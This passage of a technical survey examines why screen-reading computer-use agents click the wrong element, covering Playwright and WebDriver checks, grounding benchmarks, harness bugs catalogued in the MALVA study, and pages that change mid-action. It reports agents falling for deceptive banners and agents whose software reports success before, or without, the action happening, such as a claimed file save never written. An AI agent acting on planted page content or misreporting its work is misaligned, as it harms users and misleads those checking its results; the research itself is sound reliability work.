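Playwright's developers narrowed this gap in November 2021, according to the copy of the project's history in GitLink's *Commit Graph*. Playwright now listens for the click inside the page and checks, while the browser is delivering it, whether it is going to the intended element. If not, Playwright tries again. This is close to the combined check and click that Jiang and colleagues want from browsers, but it checks only which element receives the click, not whether the element's content has changed. The developers note that Playwright can still miss if frames, which are separate pages embedded in the main one, shift during the click, because it listens only in the frame that contains the target.

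Because the browser reports what would receive the click regardless of how it looks, a hit test also detects the fully transparent layer that a screenshot comparison misses. Like other checks inside the browser, it can't detect another program's window on top. It can also stop harmless clicks. Some websites deliberately place a transparent layer over their content to handle clicks, and according to the older Playwright notes, the tool waits for such a layer to disappear until it times out. The notes suggest forcing the click in that case, which skips the checks.

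The script still has to get past the banner. Playwright's *class page* describes a function that removes a known overlay whenever it appears. In a test, the developer knows what the overlay is, but an agent that automatically closed every overlay might accept cookies the user didn't want, or dismiss a warning that an order can't be cancelled. WebDriver has a similar setting for a browser's built-in dialogs. By default it dismisses them and returns an error, but a developer can set it to accept them all, including a confirmation to delete an account.

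### What a coordinate click leaves out

A click at a screen position skips almost all of these checks. Playwright's *Mouse* describes its coordinate click as a shortcut for moving the pointer, then pressing and releasing the button. WebDriver's coordinate click checks that the position is inside the browser's visible area, but doesn't check what is there.

| Check | Playwright, element click | WebDriver, element click | Coordinate click |
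|---|---|---|---|
| The target is still on the page | Yes | Yes | No |
| The target isn't moving | Yes | No | No |
| The target is enabled | Yes | No | No |
| The target would receive the click | Yes, including during the click | Yes, just before the click | No |
| The label, price and effect are unchanged | No | No | No |

The missing hit test is hard to add afterwards, because coordinates don't identify the element the agent wanted. The software would have to record which element was at that position when it took the screenshot, and the record would be wrong if the agent had misread the screen.

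The last row of the table matters most for purchases. When the price beside a button rises from 90 to 190 euros, as in the earlier example, every check passes because the button itself hasn't changed.

Playwright is designed to accept some replacements. In one of its examples, a website disables "Sign Up" while it checks whether a user name is available, then replaces the button with a new one that works. Playwright waits and clicks the new button, as a tester would want. But if a shop replaces "Pay €90" with "Pay €190", a locator that looks for any button containing "Pay" will match the new button too. A locator for the exact text "Pay €90" would find nothing, so Playwright would not click.

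If the price is beside the button instead of on it, checking the button's exact text doesn't help. Testers handle this with assertions, statements that must be true before a script continues, such as "the total is €90". An agent's software could do the same, but it would need a list of the facts the decision depended on. For a payment, these might include the price, the recipient, the quantity and the delivery date. If the list leaves one out, the check won't detect a change in it. As with any pre-action check, the page could also change in the short gap between the check and the click.

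### When it is safe to try again

Testers often respond to a flaky failure by running the test again. Romano and colleagues describe the overhead of retrying a single test as minimal. Retrying also adds little overhead when an agent is only reading. The agent can reload an order list five times without changing anything, as long as it doesn't act on an outdated copy.

Retrying a payment can charge the customer twice. Suppose the agent clicks "Pay" and the bank charges the card, but the confirmation page takes 40 seconds to load and the software times out with an error after 30. The next screenshot may still show the form with its "Pay" button. If the software treats this as a failed click and tries again, it may pay a second time. Some agent software makes the opposite mistake and reports success too early.

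The sequence of WebDriver's steps helps to separate errors that occur before a click from those that occur after it. The driver returns "stale element reference" and "element click intercepted" before it presses the mouse button, so after either error the click has not happened. The agent should still take a new screenshot before trying again, because something on the page has changed. A timeout while the driver is waiting for the next page comes after the click, and the agent can't tell from the error whether the website received the order.

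After such a timeout, the agent should look for the order in the customer's account before it clicks "Pay" again. If the order isn't there, the payment may still be in progress, so it is safer to wait or ask the user. A shop can prevent double payments by giving each order a unique number and ignoring a second payment request with the same number, but an agent usually can't tell from the screen whether the shop does this.

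## Misreading the screen when its appearance changes

Playwright and WebDriver can check that a click will reach the element specified in a script, but not that it is the right element. A tester chooses the element once, on a working page, whereas an agent that uses screenshots has to choose at every step, from an image whose zoom, fonts and layout vary between users and from month to month. If the agent mistakes a "Delete" button for "Confirm", every check before the click can pass and the agent will still delete the user's booking.

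### How a model points at a button

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text, including the position of any click. GTA1, an open model for choosing where to click, receives a screenshot, its height and width, and a description of an element. It outputs a pair of coordinates, such as (840, 612). Some other models output the corners of a rectangle, and the surrounding software clicks its centre.

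A model can describe a target's location correctly but give the wrong coordinates for it. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to click "Notifications" in a sidebar. The model correctly wrote that the entry was below "Privacy and data" and above "Security and logins", then gave coordinates somewhere else.

To score grounding, researchers draw a box around the target and count a click as correct if it lands inside. If the box has its top-left corner at $(x, y)$, width $w$ and height $h$, the click $(\hat{x}, \hat{y})$ is a hit when

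$$x \le \hat{x} \le x + w \quad \text{and} \quad y \le \hat{y} \le y + h.$$

Suppose the "Confirm" button in the calendar extends from 592 to 632 pixels below the top of the screen. A click at 640 lands on empty background and does nothing, while a click at 585 lands on "Delete". A benchmark counts both as misses, so its error rate doesn't measure how often clicks cause harm.

The rule also rejects some good clicks. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, carried out the clicks of three open models on a code-hosting site and an online shop. About one in five rejected clicks on the code-hosting site, and one in three in the shop, had the same effect as clicking the target. In the shop, for example, a product's picture and its title open the same page. They estimate that the rule lowers models' scores on ScreenSpot-v2, a common benchmark, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. That is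 small, but the best open models they tested already score 93 to 96%, and new models typically differ from their rivals by about a point.

### What current models hit and miss

Grounding has improved quickly. When *ScreenSpot-Pro*, a benchmark of high-resolution screenshots from 23 professional applications, appeared in 2025, the best model scored 18.9%. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 92.7% for that model, compared with 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents also finish most of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, which tests them on real desktop applications. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August and the top agent at 90.2%.

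The remaining errors are mostly on small or unlabelled targets. *PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,500 screenshots of spreadsheets, text documents and professional software. Claude Opus 5 hit 98.8% of the spreadsheet targets. In text documents, Claude Fable 5 did best with 69.6%, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 53.4%. No frontier model exceeded 50% when it had to place the cursor directly before, after or between words. An agent that places the cursor one character off when correcting a payment will enter the wrong amount. In the professional software, icons made up 38% of the targets but 57% of the failures.

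Most studies of changed screens test open models that are much smaller than the best models, so their results don't show how well the best models perform. GTA1-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, two of the models tested in GUI-Perturbed, averaged 50.1% and 40.6% on PointerBench, while Claude Fable 5 averaged 83.2%. ("7B" means seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.) These studies are still useful because they change one thing at a time, which shows what a model relies on.

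### One page, four appearances and two instructions

Wang and colleagues took 390 steps from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded browsing tasks with archived pages. They rendered each page in four ways: unchanged, at 70% zoom, with smaller text, and with new styles and shuffled buttons. For each version they wrote a direct instruction that names the target ("Click on 'Submit' button") and a relational instruction that locates it by a neighbouring element ("Click on the button above 'Email'"). They checked every step by hand and rejected any with a wrong bounding box or an ambiguous instruction.

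The test covered three 7B models that share a base model, each with and without written reasoning before the answer. The table gives the hit rate, averaged over the two settings.

| Model | Direct, original page | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational, original page | Relational, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1 | 92.8% | 89.2% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 86.9% | 83.6% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 91.0% | 84.9% | 35.0% | 29.6% |

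Relational instructions lowered the models' scores by 27 to 56 points. This drop matters even if users rarely speak that way, because many pages repeat the same button. If a calendar lists ten bookings with a "Delete" button beside each, the agent can't find the right button by its label alone and has to work out which one belongs to which row.

Larger models have trouble with this too. In *GUI-Primitives* (2026), another benchmark of spatial instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 31 to 32%. People chose the right target 96.9% of the time, but from only two candidates, so the gap overstates the models' disadvantage.

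Zooming out lowered scores by 3 to 8 points. Wang and colleagues saw some clicks land where the target would have been at normal size, and they conclude that the models had memorised typical positions. Smaller targets may also have contributed. At 70% zoom, a button covers about half its former area, so a slightly inaccurate click is more likely to miss.

Wang and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5 on up to 24,935 examples from altered pages, but its average accuracy fell slightly. The training adjusted only 0.042% of the model's parameters, so adjusting more of them might still help. Writing out their reasoning helped two of the models with relational instructions, but it made GTA1 worse at everything tested.

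### The same score with different mistakes

Restyling the pages barely changed GTA1's accuracy on relational instructions, which rose by 0.3 points. But on 21.5% of the steps the outcome changed, from a hit to a miss or the reverse. Wang and colleagues call this share the flip rate. Let $b$ be the number of hits that became misses, $c$ the number of misses that became hits, and $n$ the number of comparisons. Then

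$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{b + c}{n}, \qquad \text{net loss} = \frac{b - c}{n}.$$

With 390 steps and two reasoning settings, $n$ is 780. The published percentages correspond to $b = 83$ lost hits and $c = 85$ gained hits, so 168 outcomes changed although the total number of hits rose by two. GTA1 had about 513 hits on the original pages, so it lost about one in six of them, compared with about one in 17 with direct instructions.

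A developer can't test an agent on fifty buttons on a website, note which ones it hits, and rely on that list after a redesign. Its overall hit rate may be the same, but it may now miss "Cancel order" instead of a harmless link. Similarly, in a project with flaky tests, different tests can fail each day while the overall pass rate stays the same.

Some of the flips may not be caused by the new styles. Model outputs are often partly random, so the same screenshot can produce different answers, and Wang and colleagues did not report a repeat run on unchanged pages. Smaller text, the mildest alteration, gives a rough upper limit for this effect, flipping 16.7% of GTA1's relational outcomes and 4.2% of its direct ones. Random variation could therefore explain most of the 21.5% flip rate under restyling for relational instructions, but less than half of the 9.7% rate for direct ones. The cause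 makes little difference to a user, since one successful run is weak evidence about the next in either case.

### Weak regions of the screen

A button's position can also affect whether a model finds it. In *SCREENHAYSTACK*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed each of three simple targets, such as a red star, in every cell of a 40-by-40 grid on ten large screenshots. They asked the model to click the target each time, which gave 48,000 trials per model. All five open models had regions where accuracy dropped, which Li and colleagues call blind zones.

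The regions differed from model to model. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored below 80% in 63% of the cells. Qwen3-VL-32B had a weak band near the middle of the screen, and in its weak cells it hit 19% of the targets. Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model from the same family, fell below 80% in 8% of the cells, so a larger model's accuracy isn't always more even across the screen.

Each cell had only 30 trials, so some cells look weak by chance. A cell with a true accuracy of 85% would score below 80% about 15% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the maps predict errors on other material. They marked the worst fifth of each model's cells and found that accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro was 11.3 points lower on average for targets inside the marked regions.

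They then shifted the ScreenSpot-Pro screenshots sideways or vertically, so that whatever moved off one edge reappeared at the opposite edge. Moving a target into a weak region lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on average, and moving one out raised it by 8.1. Shifts that kept the target in the same kind of region changed accuracy by less than a point, so the shifting itself did not cause the larger changes.

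Uneven training data is a likely explanation, since menus and toolbars sit in the same few places in most programs. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on artificial examples with no targets in one part of the screen, it scored 77.4% on a test that covered the whole screen. Adding examples with targets in that part raised the score to 94.1%. With realistic data, the model scored 61.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro using the same method, compared with 60.4% when the extra examples had random positions.

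Resizing a window or scrolling a page can therefore change an agent's chance of a wrong click, even though the button looks the same. Li and colleagues tested only open models, so it isn't known whether Claude or GPT models have similar regions.

### Complete tasks on untidy screens

An agent that misses a button may notice and try again, so a single missed click doesn't always spoil a task. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how disturbances affect agents over complete tasks. They saved copies of real websites and took the source code of five Android apps, then added 42 kinds of disturbance, including cookie banners, faint text, delays and incoming calls. Seven agents attempted 207 tasks, 172 on the web and 35 on a phone, with and without the disturbances.

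The agents used strong models. Claude Computer Use ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the other six agents ran on GPT-5.5. R&D World (2026) lists OSWorld-Verified scores of 83.4% for Opus 4.8 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5.

Each agent tried every task three times, with at most ten steps per try. Wu and colleagues report Pass@3, the share of tasks an agent completes at least once in three tries. This measure is generous, since an agent with an independent 50% chance of success on each try would have a Pass@3 of 87.5%.

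Every agent scored lower, losing between 13.8% and 78.6% of its original score. These relative losses can mislead, however. Self-Operating Computer fell from 85.6% to 71.4% and WebVoyager from 31.3% to 17.9%. Both lost about 14 points, but that was 16.6% of Self-Operating Computer's original score and 42.9% of WebVoyager's. AppAgent, a phone agent, had the largest relative loss, going from 14 completed tasks out of 35 to three.

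The share of runs without an unsafe action also fell, from 98.6% to 78.6% for Claude Computer Use and from 100% to 54.3% for AppAgent. GPT-5.5 made these judgements and agreed with people 97% of the time in a pilot study. Not all unsafe actions were misreadings, because some disturbances were deceptive banners that led to a page with the words "You are hijacked!"

Wu and colleagues also counted the steps they would have to replace, delete or insert to turn an agent's clean run into its disturbed run, and divided this by the length of the clean run, so 0.8 means four changes to a five-step run. The agents' averages ranged from 0.79 to 1.34, and the average was still 0.81 when both runs succeeded. The disturbances don't account for all of this, because two undisturbed runs would also differ somewhat. A high number isn't necessarily bad. Self-Operating Computer had the highest average and also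 completed the most tasks, probably because it kept correcting itself. But in a real account, each detour involves clicks that nobody tested.

Disturbances to the screen's appearance reduced Pass@3 the least, by 16.0%, compared with 35.3% for timing disturbances and 26.7% for misleading or contradictory content. Blurring the page or removing its colours had almost no effect. For agents with strong models, an unusual font is therefore less of a problem than a page that changes at the wrong moment.

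### Coordinates, elements and numbered labels

Under visual disturbances, the three agents that click at coordinates lost less performance than the three that choose elements, which seems to contradict the advice to prefer element actions.

| Agent | What the model receives | How it chooses a target | Relative loss under visual disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenManus (web) | Text from its tools | Tool commands | 6.2% |
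| Claude Computer Use (desktop) | Screenshot | Coordinates | 6.6% |
| Self-Operating Computer (desktop) | Screenshot | Coordinates | 10.1% |
| Mobile-Agent-E (phone) | Screenshot, recognised text and icons | Coordinates | 12.5% |
| WebVoyager (web) | Labelled screenshot, element text | Elements | 20.0% |
| Browser-Use (web) | Screenshot, DOM | Elements | 41.4% |
| AppAgent (phone) | Labelled screenshot, element list | Elements | 62.5% |

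Wu and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect. The agents also differ in how they plan, remember and recover from errors, and Claude Computer Use uses a different model. The phone figures probably rest on very few tasks, since 12.5% and 62.5% are exactly one and five out of eight. The "visual" group also includes banners and embedded pages, which add elements to the DOM as well as changing the picture. The table measures unfinished tasks rather than wrong clicks, so an agent that stops because it can't find its element counts as a failure, although stopping may be its safest option.

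WebVoyager and AppAgent use a technique called set-of-marks. The software labels each clickable element in the screenshot with a number. The model picks a number and the software looks up the element, so the model never has to write coordinates. This would have prevented the "Notifications" error, where the model identified the right entry but wrote the wrong position.

Labels can't correct a model that chooses the wrong element. In another example from Wang and colleagues, a model had to click the "First Name" text box but clicked the words "First Name" above it. With labels, it could choose the wrong number just as easily. Labels can also hide part of a crowded page, and an element the software fails to detect gets no number. The losses of 20.0% and 62.5% don't suggest that labels make an agent robust, but the test didn't compare agents that differed only in their labels.

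How much labels could help depends on which error is more common. In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort the failures of an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini, a small model. They separated misreading the state of the screen from choosing the right target but missing it. On OSWorld, 73% of the failed tasks included a misreading and 28% included a miss. On WebForge, a web benchmark with many small targets, 70% of the failed tasks included a miss. An external check that compares the click with the agent's stated target could catch a miss, but not a misreading.

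When Choi and colleagues gave the agent full screenshots from similar past tasks, the share of OSWorld failures in which it missed its target rose from 27.5% to 36.1%. Cropping those screenshots to the area around each action reduced both kinds of error.

### Will better models remove the problem?

There is a strong case for waiting for models to improve. The best ScreenSpot-Pro score rose from 18.9% to 92.7% in less than two years, and current models almost never miss a spreadsheet cell. The 7B results are a poor reason to dismiss agents, because those models are far behind current ones.

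But wrong clicks add up over a task, as false aborts do. An agent that hits 99% of its targets, independently each time, will make at least one wrong click in 18% of twenty-click tasks, and one that hits 99.9% will do so in 2%. A score of 92.7% on difficult professional software means about one miss in 14. Some misses are harmless, as Yuan and colleagues showed, and agents miss easy buttons much less often. The benchmarks don't report how often the best models confuse two buttons with opposite effects, which a safety case would need.

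Progress has also been uneven. Claude Opus 5 beats Claude Fable 5 on spreadsheets but loses to it by six points on text. Wang and colleagues did not test frontier models, so their study can't show whether flips have become rare or just less frequent. RealGUINoise did find losses in models that were near the top in mid-2026, but that test mixes misreading with other problems.

As models improve, misreading will probably become an uncommon cause of wrong clicks on ordinary, clearly labelled pages. Models will keep misreading rows of identical buttons, unlabelled icons and exact positions in text for longer.

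### Knowing when not to click

A model that sometimes misreads the screen would be much safer if it could detect when its reading was uncertain. Disagreement between several readings of the same screen could signal this. Multi-view prediction gives the model several versions of a screenshot, such as different crops, and combines the answers. In PointerBench, a 32B model using this method averaged 59.3%, the best result among the 39 specialist configurations.

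The method uses the extra views to find a better answer, but software could also use them to decide when the agent shouldn't click. If the model locates "Confirm" in a different place in each of three views of the calendar, the agent shouldn't click any of them. Cropping also moves the target within the picture, which might take it out of a region where the model is less accurate. But the views will agree on a wrong answer if the model misunderstands an icon the same way each time. Each extra view also adds to the time between observing the screen and acting on it.

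Benchmarks do little to reward models for declining to click when they can't find the target. In GUI-Perturbed and ScreenHaystack, the target is always on the screen. Li and colleagues count a reply without coordinates as wrong, and Sacco and colleagues count malformed answers as wrong. A model that replies that it can't find a button therefore scores no better than one that clicks the wrong button, such as "Delete".

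A different scoring rule would change this. Suppose a hit earns one point, declining earns nothing, and a wrong click costs $k$ points. A model whose chance of a hit is $p$ gains by clicking only if $p - k(1 - p) > 0$, or

$$p > \frac{k}{1 + k}.$$

If a wrong click loses nine points, the model should click only when it is more than 90% sure. For a link that the user can undo with the back button, the penalty $k$ could be close to zero. The rule works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and accuracy can vary with something as arbitrary as the button's position.

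OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra waits for the user's input on consequential decisions. In an internal test with tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, it had a failure rate of 2.4%, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Asking the user may prevent many harmful clicks, but only if the model recognises that a decision is consequential. A model that misreads "Delete" as "Confirm" would mistake the click for the routine approval the user asked for.

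## Faults in the code between the model and the screen

An agent can read the screen correctly and still click in the wrong place. Ordinary code between the model and the screen, often called the *harness*, takes the screenshot, turns the model's answer into a click and reports what happened. In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 335 failures caused by this code in 40 open-source agents and published them as a library called MALVA.

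### From 99 defects to 335 failures

The 40 applications came from GitHub and comprised 16 web agents, 17 desktop agents and seven phone agents. Shao and colleagues gathered about 2,000 issue reports, in which users and developers describe problems. After filtering these by keyword and with a language model, they read the remaining reports and kept 208 candidates. Developers had already closed half of the candidates, so the researchers could look at the discussion and the fix. They turned the open half into 62 tasks and ran each one 20 times. In total, they confirmed 99 defects.

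They then searched the other applications for the same 99 mistakes and counted each failure they could reproduce separately, which brought the total to 335. About 70% of the library therefore comes from this search rather than from complaints. Some of the same researchers had used a similar method in *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which started from 320 confirmed reports and found 546 defects by searching 100 applications by hand.

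Because of this expansion, the percentages in the study measure how common defects are in the code, not how often agents fail in use. A fault that misplaces every click counts once, and so does a fault that appears only when two windows overlap. Mistakes that are easy to recognise in source code may count more often, because the researchers could find more copies of them. They also excluded failures that appeared in only a few runs because of an unstable environment, which may have removed some timing problems. They report that 90% of the applications had at least two types of defect, but an agent with five types may still finish most of its tasks.

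Many of the applications are also small projects, and half had fewer than about 440 stars (bookmarks) on GitHub. Commercial agents may be better tested.

### Three ways to lose track of the screen

Shao and colleagues distinguish the agent's state, which includes its screenshots and action history, from the state of the live interface, and sort the failures by how the two differ. In 26.3% of failures, the code gave the model wrong or incomplete information about the screen (*representation*). In 55.5%, it took a next step that was invalid, premature or pointless (*transition*). In 18.2%, it reported a status that did not match the screen or the resources available (*synchronization*).

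| Kind | Defect pattern | Applications affected, of 40 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Observation hallucination | 13 | The agent acts on an element, or reports a result, that doesn't exist |
| Representation | Target grounding error | 15 | The code ties the target to the wrong place or rejects a valid target |
| Representation | State exposure gap | 7 | The model gets no information about a covering window, the focus or content out of view |
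| Transition | Progress check failure | 26 | The agent repeats an action that changes nothing |
| Transition | Escalation boundary failure | 2 | The agent keeps trying at a CAPTCHA or similar barrier |
| Transition | Context budget overflow | 19 | The code sends the model more than it can accept |
| Transition | Tool schema mismatch | 25 | The code can't interpret the model's command |
| Transition | Parameter semantics error | 10 | The code changes what the command means |
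| Transition | Missing execution preconditions | 13 | The code acts before the window or program is ready |
| Synchronization | Temporal feedback mismatch | 8 | The code reports success before the screen has changed |
| Synchronization | Lifecycle propagation failure | 23 | The code mishandles the end or failure of a session, window or program |

The most common failure patterns mostly waste time or stop the agent. One program crashed because the model wrote "x=331 y=79" without a comma, but a crash like this changes nothing in the user's account. About a third of the failures (119) are more worrying because they produced wrong behaviour without a crash or an error that stopped the agent, so neither the user nor the model gets a signal that something has gone wrong.

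### Targets that don't exist and clicks that land elsewhere

AppAgent, a phone agent that chooses elements by number, once tried to tap element 70 when the software had detected only 66, and the program crashed. Checking that the number was in the current list would have caught the error before the tap. But that check would miss a number from an outdated list if the number now belongs to a different button. To catch that, the software would also have to check that the element still has the label the model saw.

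LaVague, a web agent, made the opposite mistake, a false abort. It rejected an element because something covered its centre, although other parts of the element were clickable. A hit test at several points would have found an uncovered point. WebDriver's hit test has a similar limitation.

UI-TARS-desktop, a desktop agent, had a much smaller fault. It is written partly in JavaScript and partly in Python, which round halves differently. JavaScript's usual function rounds 840.5 up to 841, while Python's rounds halves to the nearest even number, which gives 840. Both round 841.5 to 842, so the two parts disagree only sometimes. One pixel rarely matters on a large button, but it can matter at the border between two table rows. Testing both parts with the same half-pixel positions and comparing the results would have revealed the difference. The simplest fix is to round only once.

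Clevrr-Computer, another desktop agent, had a function that always gave the model a screen size of 1920 by 1080 pixels, whatever the real size. Suppose the calendar is open on a laptop with a 1366 by 768 screen, and "Confirm" is at (840, 612). If the model scales positions to the size it was given, it will output (1181, 861), which is below the bottom of the screen. A *bounds check*, which tests whether a position is on the screen, would stop that click. On a screen larger than 1920 by 1080, the same fault moves every click up and to the left, so the clicks stay on the screen and pass the bounds check. Comparing the size given to the model with the real size reported by the operating system catches the fault in both cases.

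Such mismatches are common. Anthropic's best-practice guide calls a mismatch between the coordinate scale and the image the model sees the primary cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. Mac screenshots, for example, often have twice as many pixels in each direction as the coordinate system used for clicking. Anthropic has since removed some chances for error from its desktop tool. The August 2026 version no longer accepts a declared screen size, so a request would have no field for Clevrr-Computer's fixed number. Coordinates always refer to the screenshot's pixels, and the service rejects an image that is too large instead of silently shrinking it. However, a developer who forgets to scale the coordinates back up still gets no error message.

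### The agent's own window in the way

In the study's main example, a user asks UI-TARS-desktop to send a greeting on WhatsApp. The agent minimises its main window but keeps a small, transparent status window on top of the desktop. It types the message successfully because nothing covers the text field. Then it clicks where it sees the "Send" button, but the status window covers that spot and receives the click, so the message is never sent.

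This is the invisible layer from the earlier table of failures, except that no attacker put it there. If the status window was already there when the agent took its screenshot, comparing screenshots would not help, because nothing changed before the click. A desktop hit test, which queries the operating system for the window that would receive a click at that point, would have caught it. The developers could also set the status window to let clicks through.

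The agent's own software can also intercept keys. When the program desktop-agent pressed Escape to close a failed dialog, its key listener treated this as the user's signal to stop and ended the run. The listener needed a way to distinguish the agent's key presses from the user's.

Typed text goes to whatever has the *keyboard focus*, and a screenshot may not show clearly what that is. Surf, which operates a virtual desktop, issued terminal commands before it had opened or selected a terminal window. Another agent typed a social-media query before activating the browser, and AppAgent typed a message before selecting the chat field. In each case, the software should have confirmed that the right window was open and the right field had the focus before it sent any keys. If a different chat has the focus, the agent could send private text to the wrong person.

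*WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes a web agent with a safeguard against losing typed text. One command selects the field at a given position, clears it, types the text and then reads back what the field contains. Selecting the field first prevents most of the loss, and the read-back detects lost text afterwards. Together with a repair to the Enter key, this raised the number of solved tasks from two to four in a test of ten. Ten tasks are too few to measure the benefit, but none got worse.

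The code that executes actions can change even a correctly aimed one. In autoMate, the model specified a scroll of 200 pixels, but the code scrolled by 500, a value from its own settings. Until the agent takes a new screenshot, its estimates of where things are will be off by 300 pixels. Comparing the requested distance with the command sent would have caught the error.

### Success reported before the screen has changed

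An agent called cua reported a key press as successful before the operating system had finished redrawing the screen, so the next screenshot still showed the old state. The agent may treat that screenshot as current and repeat the action. If it has just ticked a box and still sees it empty, a second click will clear it. The code lacked a check that waits for the expected change to appear before taking the next screenshot.

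Slow systems tend to hide the fault of taking a screenshot before the program has reacted. In *cua-speedrun*, a benchmark of how fast agents work, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that typical setups take two to three seconds between an action and the next screenshot, which happens to give most programs time to react. They built a faster version that takes 2 to 28 milliseconds. In one task, GPT-6 Astra opened a "Save As" dialog and received a screenshot without it. The model asked for another screenshot, which arrived 5.8 seconds later and showed the dialog, with no action in between. The faster system made the agent slower overall, at 99.0 seconds per task compared with 89.5, partly because of extra steps like this one.

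GPT-6 Astra was right to look again here. But speeding up the harness can expose a previously harmless fault. Anthropic's sample code guards against this with a fixed half-second pause after a click.

Waiting doesn't help when the action never happened. An agent called gemini-browser reported that it had saved a file, but it had never written one. To catch this error, the software has to check whether the file exists.

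### A perfect reader of the screen would still misclick

All the faults above, except the confusion over element numbers, can occur even when the model reads the screen correctly. In the WhatsApp example, the model found the "Send" button and chose the right point. A model with perfect vision would have chosen the same point, and the status window would still have received the click.

Han's agent came close to a direct test of this. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and used screenshots of 1920 by 1080 pixels. Han noticed that none of its 1,312 clicks had landed to the right of pixel 1440 or below pixel 810. To find out why, Han gave the model an artificial image with six markers at known positions. The results showed that the model's service was shrinking each screenshot to about 1440 by 810 before the model saw it. The model gave accurate positions in the smaller image, but the harness applied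 them to the full-size page without scaling them up.

Every click therefore landed at three quarters of its intended distance from the left and top edges:

$$(x_{\text{click}},\, y_{\text{click}}) = \left(\tfrac{3}{4}x,\; \tfrac{3}{4}y\right).$$

A click meant for "Confirm" at (840, 612) would land at (630, 459), about 260 pixels away. A button 100 pixels wide and 40 high would receive its click only if its centre was within 200 pixels of the screen's left edge and 80 of the top. Making the model more accurate would not help, because the error occurs after the model gives its answer.

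After Han corrected the scaling, the agent clicked within 1 to 5 pixels of the right point on three targets on a real page that it had previously missed by 122 to 189 pixels. The version with this fix solved 20 of 24 tasks, compared with eight before. It also contained other changes, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to the scaling fix, although Han attributes most of it to that. Over four entries in a public competition, further changes to the harness raised the agent's score from 31.0 to 57.0 with the same model. The first entry already included the scaling fix, so the later gain came from other repairs and from finishing more tasks in time.

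When clicks kept missing, even a capable model did not reliably notice and aim differently. In ten tasks where the agent was repeating itself, Han had the harness tell the model whenever an action had produced no detectable change. The model acknowledged the notes but carried on, and it solved none of the ten. Newer models may recover more often, but only after at least one wrong click.

Grounding benchmarks such as ScreenSpot-Pro don't detect these faults, because they score the model's answer without passing it through the code that would perform the click. An agent could therefore miss nearly all of its targets even if its model has an excellent score.

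However, faults in the harness are easier to repair than a model's misreadings, which are less regular and have no one-line fix. The scaling error was the same on every click, so one correction removed it.

### Finding the faults before release

Many of these failures come from a missing check, so Shao and colleagues built MALVAGUARD to look for missing checks. It is a *static checker*, meaning it reads a program's source code without running it. It first finds each function that calls the model, reads the screen or carries out an action. A rule for each kind of operation specifies which check should accompany it. If the tool can't find that check in the function or in helper functions in the same file, it reports a defect and suggests what kind of check to add.

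The researchers tested MALVAGUARD on 20 further applications in which they had confirmed 112 defects by hand. It produced 150 reports, of which 86 were correct (57.3% precision). Those 86 reports covered 76.8% of the known defects, but that percentage depends on the researchers' own list, which may leave out defects that nobody has noticed.

In Skyvern, a web agent, the tool correctly flagged a function that carries out an action and immediately marks it as completed without looking at the page again. It also wrongly flagged a 0.3-second pause after an Escape key press, because the pause belonged to a recovery routine that returns to the model if the next attempt fails. A wrong report takes a developer some time to read, but it doesn't interrupt a user's task as a false abort does, so about three per application seems tolerable.

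MALVAGUARD found every known defect in four patterns, including commands the code can't interpret and screen contents too large for the model. In those patterns, the check belongs right beside the operation. MALVAGUARD did worse on missing preconditions and wrong targets, where the check may be in another file or depend on how several parts work together. For example, a function that types a command may not check for an open terminal because a different file is supposed to open it first. The rounding fault in UI-TARS-desktop is similar, because the JavaScript and the Python are each correct alone and the error appears only when they are combined. Missing preconditions and wrong targets are among the patterns most likely to send an action to the wrong place, so a clean report from the tool is weak evidence that clicks will land correctly.

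Running the software can reveal faults that reading its code doesn't. Aggarwal and colleagues wrote a set of tests called CUA-AutoDebug, in which an application records every click and key press it receives. The tests compare these with the intended inputs and check that the screenshots match what the application is showing. They found several input errors in widely used agent tools. A test like this can catch a wrong scale or a rounding difference wherever in the code it arises, because it measures where the click lands. It would catch the WhatsApp fault only if the status window happened to be over one of the test application's buttons.

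## Web pages that change while the agent is thinking

Even if the model reads the screen correctly and the harness has no faults, the click reaches the page several seconds after the screenshot. Jiang and colleagues give an example from the Forbes home page. The page finishes loading, and the agent chooses a link to continue reading. While the model is still working, an advertisement loads and partly covers the link. The click lands on the advertisement and opens the advertiser's page, even though nobody attacked the agent. A person would usually see the advertisement appear and avoid it, but the agent doesn't take another screenshot until after the click.

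### Nine built pages and five real websites

Jiang and colleagues built DynWeb, a benchmark of nine artificial pages, to test agents under such changes. Each page comes with a simple instruction, a change on a fixed schedule, and a rule for judging the outcome. They added five cases on real websites that change in similar ways, and people watched those runs so they could stop any harmful ones.

| What changes | Built pages | Real websites |
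|---|---|---|
| Interface | A subscription pop-up covers the "Enter" button; a carousel rotates from advertisement A to B; a late advertisement pushes item A down | Rotating promotions on eBay and on Amazon |
| Data | A plane ticket rises from $500 to $700; a rising share price drops; an item sells out; an auction bid rises from $500 to $700 | Apple's share price on Yahoo Finance; Bitcoin's price on CoinMarketCap; a shared spreadsheet in Google Sheets |
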